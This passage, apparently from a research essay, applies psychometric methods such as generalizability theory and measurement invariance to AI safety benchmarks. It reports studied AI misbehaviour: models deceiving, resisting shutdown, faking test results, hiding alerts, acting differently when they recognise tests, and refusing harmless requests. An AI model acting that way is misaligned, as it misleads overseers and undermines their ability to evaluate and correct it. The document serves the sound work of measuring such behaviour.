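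A model may also refuse a harmless request because it misunderstands it, rather than out of habit. If a model can't tell a frozen process from a person, its high refusal rate comes from limited capability and may well fall as the model improves. Matched pairs can't separate habit from misunderstanding without a further check, such as asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful.

A habit of refusing has real consequences, unlike a habit of answering 5. If the question is how often a criminal would get help, the raw refusal rate is the right measure, and model A in the table is safer than model B because it refuses more harmful requests. The difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests matters more when somebody wants to infer a disposition from refusals and predict behavior in other situations. A model that refuses out of general caution may behave quite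 differently in the middle of an agentic task, where it has already accepted the work and the harmful step looks like every other step.

In tests of sycophancy, a habit of agreeing may be what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose one user says a contract is valid, another says it is void, and the model agrees with both. On a personality questionnaire, the analyst would treat agreement with opposite statements as response bias and remove it. Here the same pattern is sycophancy, so subtracting it would remove the disposition along with the bias. To find out whether the model is deferring to users or just tends to say yes, the evaluator could present the same two claims without attributing them to anyone.

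Deception suites need a different kind of paired scenario. If a scenario tests whether a model admits that a tool has failed, a model that always reports failure will look honest. Running the same scenario with a working tool would expose this. But a false report of failure could also be deceptive, for instance if the model makes it to avoid further work. Evaluators should report the error rates for working and broken tools separately, and read the transcripts before attributing false reports of failure to habit.

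## Are model dispositions traits, or responses to particular scenarios?

Even if a model's answering habits don't affect its deception score, the score may not describe a general tendency to deceive. It may only be an average of the model's reactions to the scenarios the evaluator chose. Meyer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models have stable dispositions at all. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since the 1960s, and their methods need few changes to work for models.

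### The person–situation debate

If honesty is a trait, children who are more honest than others in the classroom should also be more honest on the playground. Psychologists test this by ranking people on a behaviour in two situations and correlating the rankings. Mischel (1968), in *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed decades of such research and concluded that the correlations were too low to support the usual idea of a trait. He later wrote that researchers had spent years looking for consistency in the wrong places. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* credits the 1968 book with starting much of the debate over whether the person or the situation matters more.

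In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are too unreliable to reveal a trait, and that averages over many occasions are much better. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) reports that he showed this for several kinds of behaviour. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if scores in two situations correlate at 0.17, averages over two separate sets of 20 situations will correlate at 0.80. The averages must cover different situations, because averaging many occasions in one situation shows that people behave consistently there, but not that they rank the same way elsewhere.

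Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that averaging behavior across situations reveals stable differences between people, but they object that it throws away information. San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles on average, but a meteorologist who knew only the averages couldn't forecast the weather. They propose that much of personality consists of stable if–then patterns, such as "if an adult warns him, he becomes aggressive".

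Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The researchers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They measured each child's behaviour relative to the average child in the same situation, which removes any effect the situation has on all the children. Then they split each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations between the two sets.

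If the deviations were noise, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was far more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. The pattern for verbal aggression was just as stable (0.48) across the three unpleasant situations alone, so it didn't only reflect a difference between pleasant and unpleasant situations.

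If–then patterns may also explain why people believe in traits. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students in situations that called for conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their if–then patterns were stable, with a correlation near 0.5, while the other students' patterns were hardly stable.

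*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) keeps the concept of a trait but divides it into two parts. The descriptive part is the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour. Extraverts and introverts are both sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but in different proportions. The explanatory part is whatever produces that distribution, including the person's reactions to situations. On this view, someone can have a trait and still behave very inconsistently. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72–74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour was within persons rather than between them. People's averages can still differ reliably despite this much variation.

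### What each view predicts for a model

| View | Prediction when many models take many scenarios |
|---|---|
| Situations dominate (Mischel, 1968) | A model's rank in one scenario barely predicts its rank in another. |
| Averages reveal traits (Epstein) | Single scenarios rank models differently, but averages over two random sets of scenarios agree, and agree better as the sets grow. |
| If–then patterns (Mischel and Shoda) | A model's high and low points recur in new scenarios that share the relevant features. |
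| Distributions (Fleeson and Jayawickreme) | The spread and shape of a model's rates, as well as the average, recur in a new sample of scenarios. |

The first two rows agree about single scenarios, so a low correlation between two scenarios can't decide between them. Only the averages can.

The last row matters because two models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of runs. The first misbehaves in 5% of the runs of every scenario, and the second misbehaves in every run of one scenario in twenty. An evaluator who found the second model's bad scenario could avoid it or train against it, but the first model has no such scenario. Real models may be closer to the second pattern, since those tested by Taubenfeld and colleagues mostly repeated the same choice in more than 90% of their samples.

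### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which relies on the same logic of averaging as Epstein's reply, separates the reasons why models' scores differ. In the simplest case there are three sources of variance:

- σ²_m is the variance between models' long-run averages over all the scenarios of interest.
- σ²_ms is the model-by-scenario interaction, which arises because scenarios rank the models differently.
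- σ²_e is the residual, the variation from run to run.

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the first source. With *s* scenarios and *r* runs of each,

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms/*s* + σ²_e/(*sr*))

More runs reduce only the residual, while more scenarios reduce both the interaction and the residual. Take invented variances of 0.10 for models, 0.30 for the interaction and 0.20 for the residual:

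| Test | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 1 run | 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20) | 0.17 |
| 1 scenario, 1,000 runs | 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30 + 0.0002) | 0.25 |
| 20 scenarios, 5 runs each | 0.10/(0.10 + 0.015 + 0.002) | 0.85 |
| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.10/(0.10 + 0.003 + 0.002) | 0.95 |

The 0.17 is also the expected correlation between models' scores in two different scenarios. Mischel was troubled by correlations this weak. When scores are averaged over 20 scenarios, the same models and variances give the strong result that Epstein predicted.

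The test with 1,000 runs is the misleading one, because three-quarters of the variance in its scores reflects how the models react to its single scenario. The test would still look extremely reliable, since repeating it would give almost exactly the same scores.

G applies to ranking models tested on the same scenarios. How tempting a scenario is for models in general affects all their scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking and is left out of G. It does matter if the evaluator compares a score with a fixed limit, because a more tempting set of scenarios would move every model's score closer to the limit. If scenarios differ in temptation with a variance of 0.40, averaging over 20 of them adds 0.02 to the denominator, and the coefficient for 20 scenarios with five runs each falls from 0.85 to 0.73.

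The calculation so far also assumes that the 20 scenarios are a random sample of everything the evaluator cares about. Usually they come from one suite, so they share a team of writers, a judge and a definition of deception. Suppose that suites also rank the models differently, with a model-by-suite variance of 0.10. If all 20 scenarios come from one suite, that variance isn't averaged out at all:

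G = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.015 + 0.002) = 0.46

Adding scenarios to the same suite could never raise G above 0.50, but taking five scenarios from each of four suites would raise it to 0.70 with no extra runs.

An evaluator who cares only about situations like those in the suite can count the model-by-suite variance as part of what the test should measure, which makes G 0.20/0.217, or 0.92. The same scores therefore have a G of 0.92 or 0.46, depending on how far the evaluator wants to generalize. A published reliability coefficient means little unless the report also states the range of situations it is meant to cover.

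### Gringras's estimate

Gringras applied this theory to his data from six models, which were tested on four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. He treated the benchmarks and scaffolds as samples from larger sets. The main analysis covers five models because the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable sycophancy results. For a model's average over all 16 combinations of benchmark and scaffold, G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

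The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at 58.8% of the random variance. Gringras estimates the variance between models' general levels of safety at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. His other figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 8.5 points for the interaction. A model's score on a new benchmark would therefore depend far more on how it responds to that particular benchmark than on how safe it is in general.

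Each benchmark contains hundreds of questions, so this interaction resembles the model-by-suite variance in the invented example. Adding questions to the same four benchmarks wouldn't remove it. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give a G of 0.51. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take almost 50 benchmarks.

The model-by-benchmark interaction also explains more variation than differences between models in another of his analyses, which covers individual outcomes, each either safe or unsafe. The interaction explains 1.9% of the variation there, and differences between models explain 1.5%. Both shares are small because 77.6% of the variation is between outcomes for the same model, benchmark and scaffold, and a further 15.1% arises because some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect how models rank.

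The estimate of 0.251 is extremely uncertain. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models with replacement, so a typical resample contained only three or four different models. G rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini. It was zero before he excluded faulty records. He concludes only that the data don't support basing deployment decisions on a single safety score, and he could conclude little more from five models.

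### When the tested model explains most of the variance

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, report a result that seems to support the trait view much more strongly. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model (the auditor) to play the user and another (the judge) to grade the conversation. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" form with its refusals suppressed. They ran each combination of tested model, auditor and judge ten times.

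The identity of the tested model had the largest effect on the score, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial η² compares each source of variation only with the unexplained variation, so the three values add up to more than 1 and aren't shares of one total. If the sources overlap little, the tested model accounts for roughly 39% of the total variance, which is still the largest share. Normal and abliterated models gave similar results when analyzed separately, so the result doesn't depend on mixing them.

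But every run used the same eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, so anything specific to how a model reacts to those eight counts as an effect of the model. In the invented example with 20 scenarios from one suite, 99% of the variance in scores (0.215 of 0.217) would count as an effect of the model, although only 46% would carry over to other suites. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a component for the scenario set would take many more sets than they could feasibly use.

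They also report that scores stabilize after ten runs. For the normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run mean by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the mean of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. But a gap of about 0.9 would be expected simply because those nine runs are among the ten. Judging from the single-run figure, a ten-run mean typically lies about 2.8 points from the model's long-run average on these scenarios. That is accurate enough for many comparisons, but it reflects only the residual and doesn't address the interaction.

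Gautam and colleagues compared two candidate models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, and found that which one was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. This is direct evidence of an interaction between model and scenario. The same study also found a large effect of the tested model.

### Places, life events and bad smells

If dispositions are stable, irrelevant changes of context should have little effect. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (software that runs a model as an agent). It repeated the questionnaire after telling the system that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events, such as divorce or losing a job.

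Without that context, the scores barely changed over five repetitions, which Yu and colleagues describe as a stable native personality. In terms of G, this is like running one scenario many times. Adding a place changed some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trait scores by up to 10 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. In GPT-4o-mini, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points, but it fell by nearly 20 in several places when AutoGen, one of the two frameworks, ran the same model. In these results, the disposition seems to belong to the model and its software together.

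These shifts may overstate how much context changes a model. The prompts included explicit instructions to consider where the model was or what had happened to it, so a model that answered differently in a bar scenario may have been following those instructions. The answers are also self-descriptions, which are poor evidence of behaviour.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave no such instruction. They drew on experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. They inserted a short, irrelevant story before each moral question. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and one example was a description of a foul smell. They tested three small open-weight models and GPT-4.1.

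One set of questions had a clear right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30% on average. Only part of that drop was due to unpleasantness, because neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the probability. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by a little over 10% on average in the most affected model.

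Unpleasant stories also made some models more critical of other people. Qwen3 4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong was more than 15% higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on these questions or when judging disputes people posted online.

The models shifted by different amounts, which counts against a stable trait here, since an equal shift would leave their ranking intact. Susceptibility to irrelevant text could itself be a stable difference between models, which an average moral score would hide. Sensitivity to scaffolds could be another. In Gringras's data, a model's safety rate on a benchmark varied between scaffolds by an average of 27.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2, but by only 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro (on three benchmarks).

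### Conditions that change misbehaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to looking for if–then patterns in misbehaviour itself. Their 11 environments include a spam filter that could hide a security alert about AI, and an assistant that could fail to send an email its user asked for. They argue for studying how misbehaviour changes with conditions rather than how often it occurs.

Their reason is that the rate of a behaviour can be explained in too many ways. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model resists shutdown, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that manipulates it and could have produced almost any other behaviour with the same effort. Repeating the scenario without the threat to the model helps to distinguish these explanations, provided that nobody tuned the scenario with the threat in place.

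Six of the 12 conditions varied in the study were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six included the date and the names of the tags around the model's reasoning. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the misbehaviour, and misbehaviour in more capable models didn't depend more on the strategic conditions.

The strong effects of some conditions count against the simplest trait view, on which a model misbehaves at about the same rate everywhere. They don't yet show that models have individual if–then patterns in Mischel and Shoda's sense. The camp study removed the effects that situations had on all the children and examined what remained in each child's behavior. The pooled analysis instead estimates the shared effects, and assumes that each condition has the same effect in every model and environment.

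An evaluator could run a version of the camp analysis on the published transcripts. They would estimate each model's reaction to each of the 12 conditions in half of the environments, subtract the average reaction across models, and correlate the differences with those from the other half. Some environments are variations on one scenario, so those would have to stay in the same half. A clearly positive average correlation would mean that models have their own stable sensitivities. For example, one model might react unusually strongly to threats wherever they occur.

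### Differences between models and variation within one

Factor analysis of a table of models finds out which behaviours go together across models. It doesn't reveal which behaviours go together when a single model moves from one situation to another, and the two can have opposite signs. In this invented example, three models fill in a report about a test that they never ran. One form requires a result, and the other allows blanks:

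| Model | Result required: fabricates | Result required: omits | Blanks allowed: fabricates | Blanks allowed: omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Averaged over the two forms, model A commits each kind of deception 6% of the time, model B 20% and model C 35%. Fabrication and omission therefore correlate perfectly across models, and a factor analysis would find one factor, which an analyst would probably name deceptiveness. Within each model, the two behaviours move in opposite directions when the form changes, because a model that can leave the result blank can do that instead of inventing one. A change of form that reduces fabrication would therefore increase omission, but an evaluator who took the factor for a mechanism inside the model would expect it to reduce both.

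Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor describes only differences between models. Even if the factor is real, it may not predict how a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, changes from one conversation to the next. The way measures relate to each other within a model can also differ between models. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, self-descriptions and behaviour rose together within one Claude model but moved in opposite directions within another.

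Conversely, if every developer trained models to exactly the same level of caution, no factor analysis could find caution, because it would not vary between models. It might still strongly influence what each model does.

To study structure within a model, researchers have to vary its situation or its internals. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, varied the internals of a model with 8 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each of the Big Five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low on the trait, and looked for features that distinguished them. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After rewording, the counts were 349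 and 20.

Increasing or decreasing the activity of these features shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. This shows that a single internal variable can influence behaviour in many situations, as a trait would have to. It doesn't show that such variables explain the model's behaviour when nobody is manipulating them, or that other models differ along them.

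*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) offers some evidence of if–then patterns from inside a model. The researchers asked the model 1,200 questions on each of four topics and recorded the activity of neurons associated with personality. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity and formed distinct clusters. But the clusters could reflect vocabulary more than personality, because questions on different topics use different words and the method used to display the clusters is designed to find whatever separates the topics. Rewording the questions without changing the situations, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be a useful check.

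### Weighing the three readings

Refusals are hard to explain only as responses to particular scenarios, and strictness about harmful requests looks like a trait, though a fairly narrow one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain different prompts, yet models' scores on them correlate at 0.89. Those scores are averages over many prompts, so the result is the kind Epstein would have predicted and doesn't conflict with the weak correlations Mischel reported between single situations.

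The evidence is much weaker for a broad trait such as deceptiveness or safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation between refusal and truthfulness, and the largest component in Gringras's analysis was the interaction between model and benchmark. V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 also ranked in opposite orders on tool use and coding, which a single trait could not explain if the tasks work the same way for both models.

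This reversal fits an if–then reading, in which one model deceives more when it calls tools and the other when it writes code. Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same rates as Sonnet 5 on every family of task, which suggests that the pattern isn't just noise. But both models did the same tasks under the same judge, so the pattern could be specific to those tasks. An if–then reading can also fit any result after the fact, since it can use a separate rule for each scenario. It is informative only if the rules hold in scenarios that weren't used to find them.

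The three readings differ partly in how broad the "if" is. A situationist expects a rule to apply to one scenario, while a rule such as "if deception would serve its goal, it deceives" covers so many cases that most people would call it a disposition. Mischel and Shoda argue that older research defined situations too superficially, by places and activities such as the dining hall or woodworking. They used features that can occur in any of those places, such as teasing or a warning. "Coding" and "tool use" are also superficial labels, whereas goal conflict and a lack of oversight are features that can occur in either.

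Running the same scenarios again can't separate the readings, because all three predict that a model will repeat itself. New scenarios can. The table gives the expected correlation between two sets of single-run scores, for variances that add up to 0.60 in every column. The residual is always 0.20, and the remaining 0.40 belongs to the model in general (trait), to its reaction to a feature (if–then), to its reaction to one particular scenario (situation), or to a mixture of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10:

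| Comparison | Trait | If–then | Situation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenario, run twice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| New scenario, same feature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| New scenario, different feature | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

An evaluator filling in such a table for real models would need several scenarios for each feature, preferably written by different teams so that a shared style isn't mistaken for a shared feature. They would also need a few dozen models from different developers, because correlations based on five or ten models would be too imprecise to distinguish 0.17 from 0.50.

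Choosing the features is harder. Mischel and Shoda warn that stable patterns will look unstable if the researcher chooses features that don't matter to the people studied. They chose theirs by asking children and staff to describe campers and noting the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". An evaluator could look in transcripts for the circumstances that models mention before they misbehave. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the evaluator would still need to test each candidate feature by adding and removing it in coding, email and customer-service tasks.

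## Which comparisons remain sound when invariance fails?

If one developer's models react unusually strongly to some feature, such as a failed test, scenarios with that feature will have differential item functioning (DIF). Whether this spoils a comparison depends on the size and direction of the DIF, and on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Reversed rankings and hidden differences

Suppose a suite has four scenarios, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Model A has θ = 0.3, so it misbehaves in each with probability σ(0.3), or 57%, and its expected total is 2.30. Model B comes from another developer and has θ = 0, but two of the scenarios add 0.8 to the log-odds of misbehaviour for that developer's models. B misbehaves 50% of the time in two scenarios and 69% of the time in the other two, so its expected total is 2.38, which is higher than A's even though B is less disposed to misbehave.

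More data won't help. If the evaluator ran each scenario 2,500 times, B would have a more than 99% chance of getting the higher count.

Wallin and Huang give a general formula for the effect of DIF on a total score:

D(θ) = Σ [P_B(θ) − P_A(θ)]

For each scenario, the bracket is the difference in the probability of misbehaviour between two models with the same θ, one from each developer. Here D(0) is 0.38, which outweighs the 0.30 that A's stronger disposition adds to its total. The ranking would be right if A's θ were above about 0.38, or if the suite had four sound scenarios alongside the two faulty ones.

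Small DIF effects in the same direction add up. Cichrová and colleagues say that items with negligible DIF can generally stay in a test because they barely affect total scores, which is reasonable for a single item. A shift of 0.4 logits counts as negligible (a delta of 0.94), but if 20 of 40 scenarios have that shift against B, B's expected total rises from 20 to 22. A model with no DIF and a θ of 0.2 would have the same expected total.

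Effects in opposite directions can cancel. If B has DIF of +0.8 on one of the four scenarios and −0.8 on another, it misbehaves 69% of the time in the first and 31% in the second, and its expected total is 2.00, the same as without DIF. The total is sound, but a breakdown by topic or a shorter suite that kept only one of the two scenarios would be misleading. At other levels of θ, the cancellation is only approximate. For a model with θ = 1, the total would be 2.87 instead of 2.92.

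### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to drop the two faulty scenarios. A's expected total is then 1.15 and B's is 1.00, which is the right order. This assumes that the remaining scenarios are invariant, and the responses alone can't confirm that. Dropping scenarios also narrows the suite. If the dropped scenarios were the only ones about failed tools, the score no longer covers failed tools.

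Partial invariance keeps every scenario but gives the flagged ones separate parameters for each developer, using the others as anchors. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), a study of survey questions, describes full scalar invariance as often unrealistic and treats partial invariance as sufficient for comparing group averages. Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013) report in *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* that some researchers consider two invariant items enough, though others have disputed the procedure. They also warn that the procedure corrects only the estimated trait (θ). Raw totals still contain the differential item functioning (DIF), so a partial-invariance analysis doesn't improve a leaderboard of percentages unless the leaderboard publishes θ instead.

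The flagged scenarios still help rank models from the same developer. They provide almost no information about the gap between developers, because the separate parameters absorb it. If the evaluator has only one model from B's developer, giving a scenario its own parameters for that developer has the same effect as dropping the scenario.

Approximate invariance allows every scenario to differ a little. The analyst gives each difference a prior centred on zero. With a prior variance of 0.01, the analyst expects about 95% of the differences to lie within 0.2 of zero. The analyst doesn't have to choose anchors, but the method assumes that the differences are small and roughly balance out. In the example, the four differences (0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8) don't balance. The prior favours a scale on which they average zero, so B's estimated θ becomes 0.4, higher than A's.

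Van de Schoot and colleagues simulated two groups answering four items. Approximate invariance with that prior overestimated the gap between the groups by about 7% when all four items had small differences and by about 400% when all four had large ones. They recommend partial invariance for a few large differences and approximate invariance for many small ones. The second recommendation is doubtful, because they acknowledge that partial invariance gave less bias and more accurate intervals in their own test with small differences on every item.

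The alignment method is meant for comparing many groups, and *IRT studies of many groups* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2014) applies it to yes-or-no items. The method first fits a configural model, which gives every group the same factor structure but separate parameters. It then shifts and rescales the groups' factors until a few parameters differ a lot and most hardly differ. Because the first step assumes a shared factor structure, the method can't help if misbehaviour has a different structure in each group.

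With two sound scenarios and two faulty ones, alignment cannot tell whether B has θ = 0, with DIF of 0.8 on the last two, or θ = 0.8, with DIF of −0.8 on the first two. Another sound scenario would make it favour θ = 0, which is correct, whereas another faulty one would make it favour θ = 0.8. Muthén and Asparouhov suggest that the results are trustworthy if no more than about 25% of the parameters differ between groups. But in the simulations they cite, good results with 60 groups required 1,000 respondents per group, and no developer has close to 1,000 models.

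If A and B are typical of their developers' models and the evaluator has plenty of data, the methods give these results:

| Method | Assumption | Estimated θ for B (true value 0; A's is 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore DIF | All four scenarios are invariant | 0.38 |
| Drop the last two, or free their parameters | The first two are invariant | 0 |
| Approximate invariance | Differences are small and balance out | 0.4 |
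| Alignment | Only a few scenarios differ | 0 or 0.8 |

The evaluator could also report a separate score for each pair of scenarios. A misbehaves 57% of the time on each pair, while B misbehaves 50% of the time on the first pair and 69% on the last. Reporting the pairs separately requires the weakest assumptions, since the evaluator doesn't need to know which pair is faulty. But an overall ranking still requires choosing how much weight to give each pair, and here the weights determine which model looks worse.

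### When a flagged scenario should stay

Cichrová and colleagues advise keeping a flagged item if the second trait behind the DIF is part of what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer's training rewarded code that passed its tests, and its models now fake the results when a test fails. In a deception suite with 100 scenarios, the three about failing tests might have large DIF, but dropping them would hide real deception. If the DIF arose because the judge misread that developer's formatting, the evaluator should rescore the scenarios or remove them, since the developer's models haven't behaved any differently from others.

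Serious misbehaviour may well appear in only a few scenarios and only in one developer's models, the pattern that differential item functioning (DIF) tests flag. Automatically removing flagged scenarios from a safety suite is therefore riskier than removing flagged questions from a school exam. A scenario kept for this reason should also count in the comparison between developers, because giving it separate parameters for each developer would remove the difference from that comparison, much as dropping it would.

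To avoid favouring a developer, the evaluator should decide what belongs to the behaviour of interest before looking at who benefits. The evaluator should also consider how much weight each kind of scenario gets. Three scenarios with failing tests in a set of 100 can change a score by at most three points, which may be far too little if tests fail in a third of real coding sessions.

The ranking in the opening example is still correct for some purposes. If a company's work closely resembles those four scenarios, B will misbehave more often there than A.

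### What each claim requires

The table starts with the least demanding claim:

| Claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| One model's rate on one scenario | Enough runs and an accurate judge |
| A ranking within a suite | The same wording, settings and scoring for every model, and DIF too small to reverse the order |
| A ranking across suites | Both suites measure the same disposition |
| A difference in level between developers | Full or partial scalar invariance, and enough independent models from each |
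| A forecast for deployment | Test tasks that resemble real ones, and models that behave the same way in both |

Estimating how often a model misbehaves on a single scenario does not require invariance. If the model misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs, its long-run rate on that scenario is probably between 22% and 40%, whatever the scenario measures.

A ranking within a suite remains sound despite DIF if it only orders the models by how often they misbehaved in these scenarios. If it is supposed to order their dispositions, DIF matters, and the evaluator should compare D(θ) with the gap between the models. DIF between developers doesn't affect rankings of models from the same developer.

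The scoring rule can also change a ranking. R-Judge tests whether models recognize unsafe actions in transcripts, and 52.7% of its cases are unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that a program answering "unsafe" every time would get an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they scored. OpenAI's o3-mini, which almost never raised a false alarm, scored only slightly higher than that program, at 0.702. Under balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, the program would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

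Rankings across suites don't require matching thresholds if every model takes both suites. Otherwise the evaluator also has to link the scales.

Claims about levels are harder to support because they depend on which scenarios are used as anchors. When it is unclear which scenarios are sound, Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis under different plausible assumptions and reporting how much the answer changes. In the running example, B's θ is 0.3 below A's if the first two scenarios are the anchors, but 0.5 above it if the last two are. An evaluator with no independent reason to prefer one pair can't say which developer's models are more disposed to misbehave.

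A forecast for one model requires that its behaviour in tests match its behaviour in deployment, but not that scores be invariant across developers, so the requirements in the table aren't strictly cumulative. The evidence that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in deployment is weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalize to real use. No study rated highly on generalizing to real use. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so newer work may do better. But Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could be realistic enough for the most dangerous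 properties.

Companies and governments nevertheless rely partly on such evaluations when deciding whether to release models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Correcting the scores for models' ability to recognize tests would be difficult. Nayan and colleagues compared several ways of measuring that ability, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A model's result on one measure is therefore a poor guide to how much its safety score needs correcting.

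### Comparisons over time

When a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, the two generations are the groups, and scenarios can have DIF between them too. A scenario's text may enter the training data, newer models may be better at recognizing it as a test, or scores may get so close to the maximum that they can barely differ. As with comparisons between developers, a shift shared by every scenario can't be distinguished from a change in disposition by the scores alone.

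Test recognition alone could produce a large drop in measured misbehavior. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves in 50% of the scenarios it takes to be real and 12% of those it recognizes as tests. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 80% of the suite instead of 20%, the overall rate falls from 42% to 20%.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) provides some evidence of how old prompts compare with new ones. It updates a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests by having language models rewrite the old prompts and write new ones for 21 additional risks. Fourteen models answered both sets in English, and the same judge scored them from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new set, but the changes were very uneven:

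| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 20 points safer than Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts and 2 points less safe on the new ones. Two models had perfect scores on both sets, and among the other twelve the rank correlation between the sets is 0.69. The paper says the largest drops were among the most compliant models, but Kimi K2 had the second-highest score of these twelve on the old prompts.

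This would happen if some newer models had learned to refuse the 2024 prompts in particular, but the new prompts may simply be harder. Llama 3 8B scored 0.09 lower on them, even though it came out before the 2024 benchmark and so can't have trained on its prompts. Half of the new prompts open with an appeal to authority designed to weaken refusals, and some cover risks the old set didn't include. The results are good evidence that the choice of prompts affects the ranking, but only weak evidence of drift.

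The two perfect scores belong to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached either model. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.56 on the new prompts. Comparing the two OpenAI scores therefore gives no evidence about whether GPT-5.5 is less willing than GPT-4o to help with harmful requests, though the moderated service may well be safer.

Scores can also stop distinguishing between models before they reach the maximum. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, of which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores were bunched together. On a saturated safety suite, a successor model could be several times more likely to misbehave than its predecessor without a visible change in its score.

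A rise in misbehaviour is harder to attribute to drift than a fall, because training on the scenarios and recognizing them as tests would usually lower the rate. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest rises were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. These rises are better evidence of a real change than the five falls. They could still reflect greater capability rather than a stronger disposition, if the newer agents are better at finding ways around a rule.

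Researchers who compare exam results over time face similar problems. Muthén and Asparouhov used alignment to compare 14-year-olds' civic knowledge in 14 countries in 1999 and 2009, based on 17 questions that appeared in both surveys. About 22% of the item parameters differed between groups, just within their rough limit. Scores fell in most countries, and Muthén and Asparouhov recommend checking whether changes in question order or students' motivation contributed to the decline.

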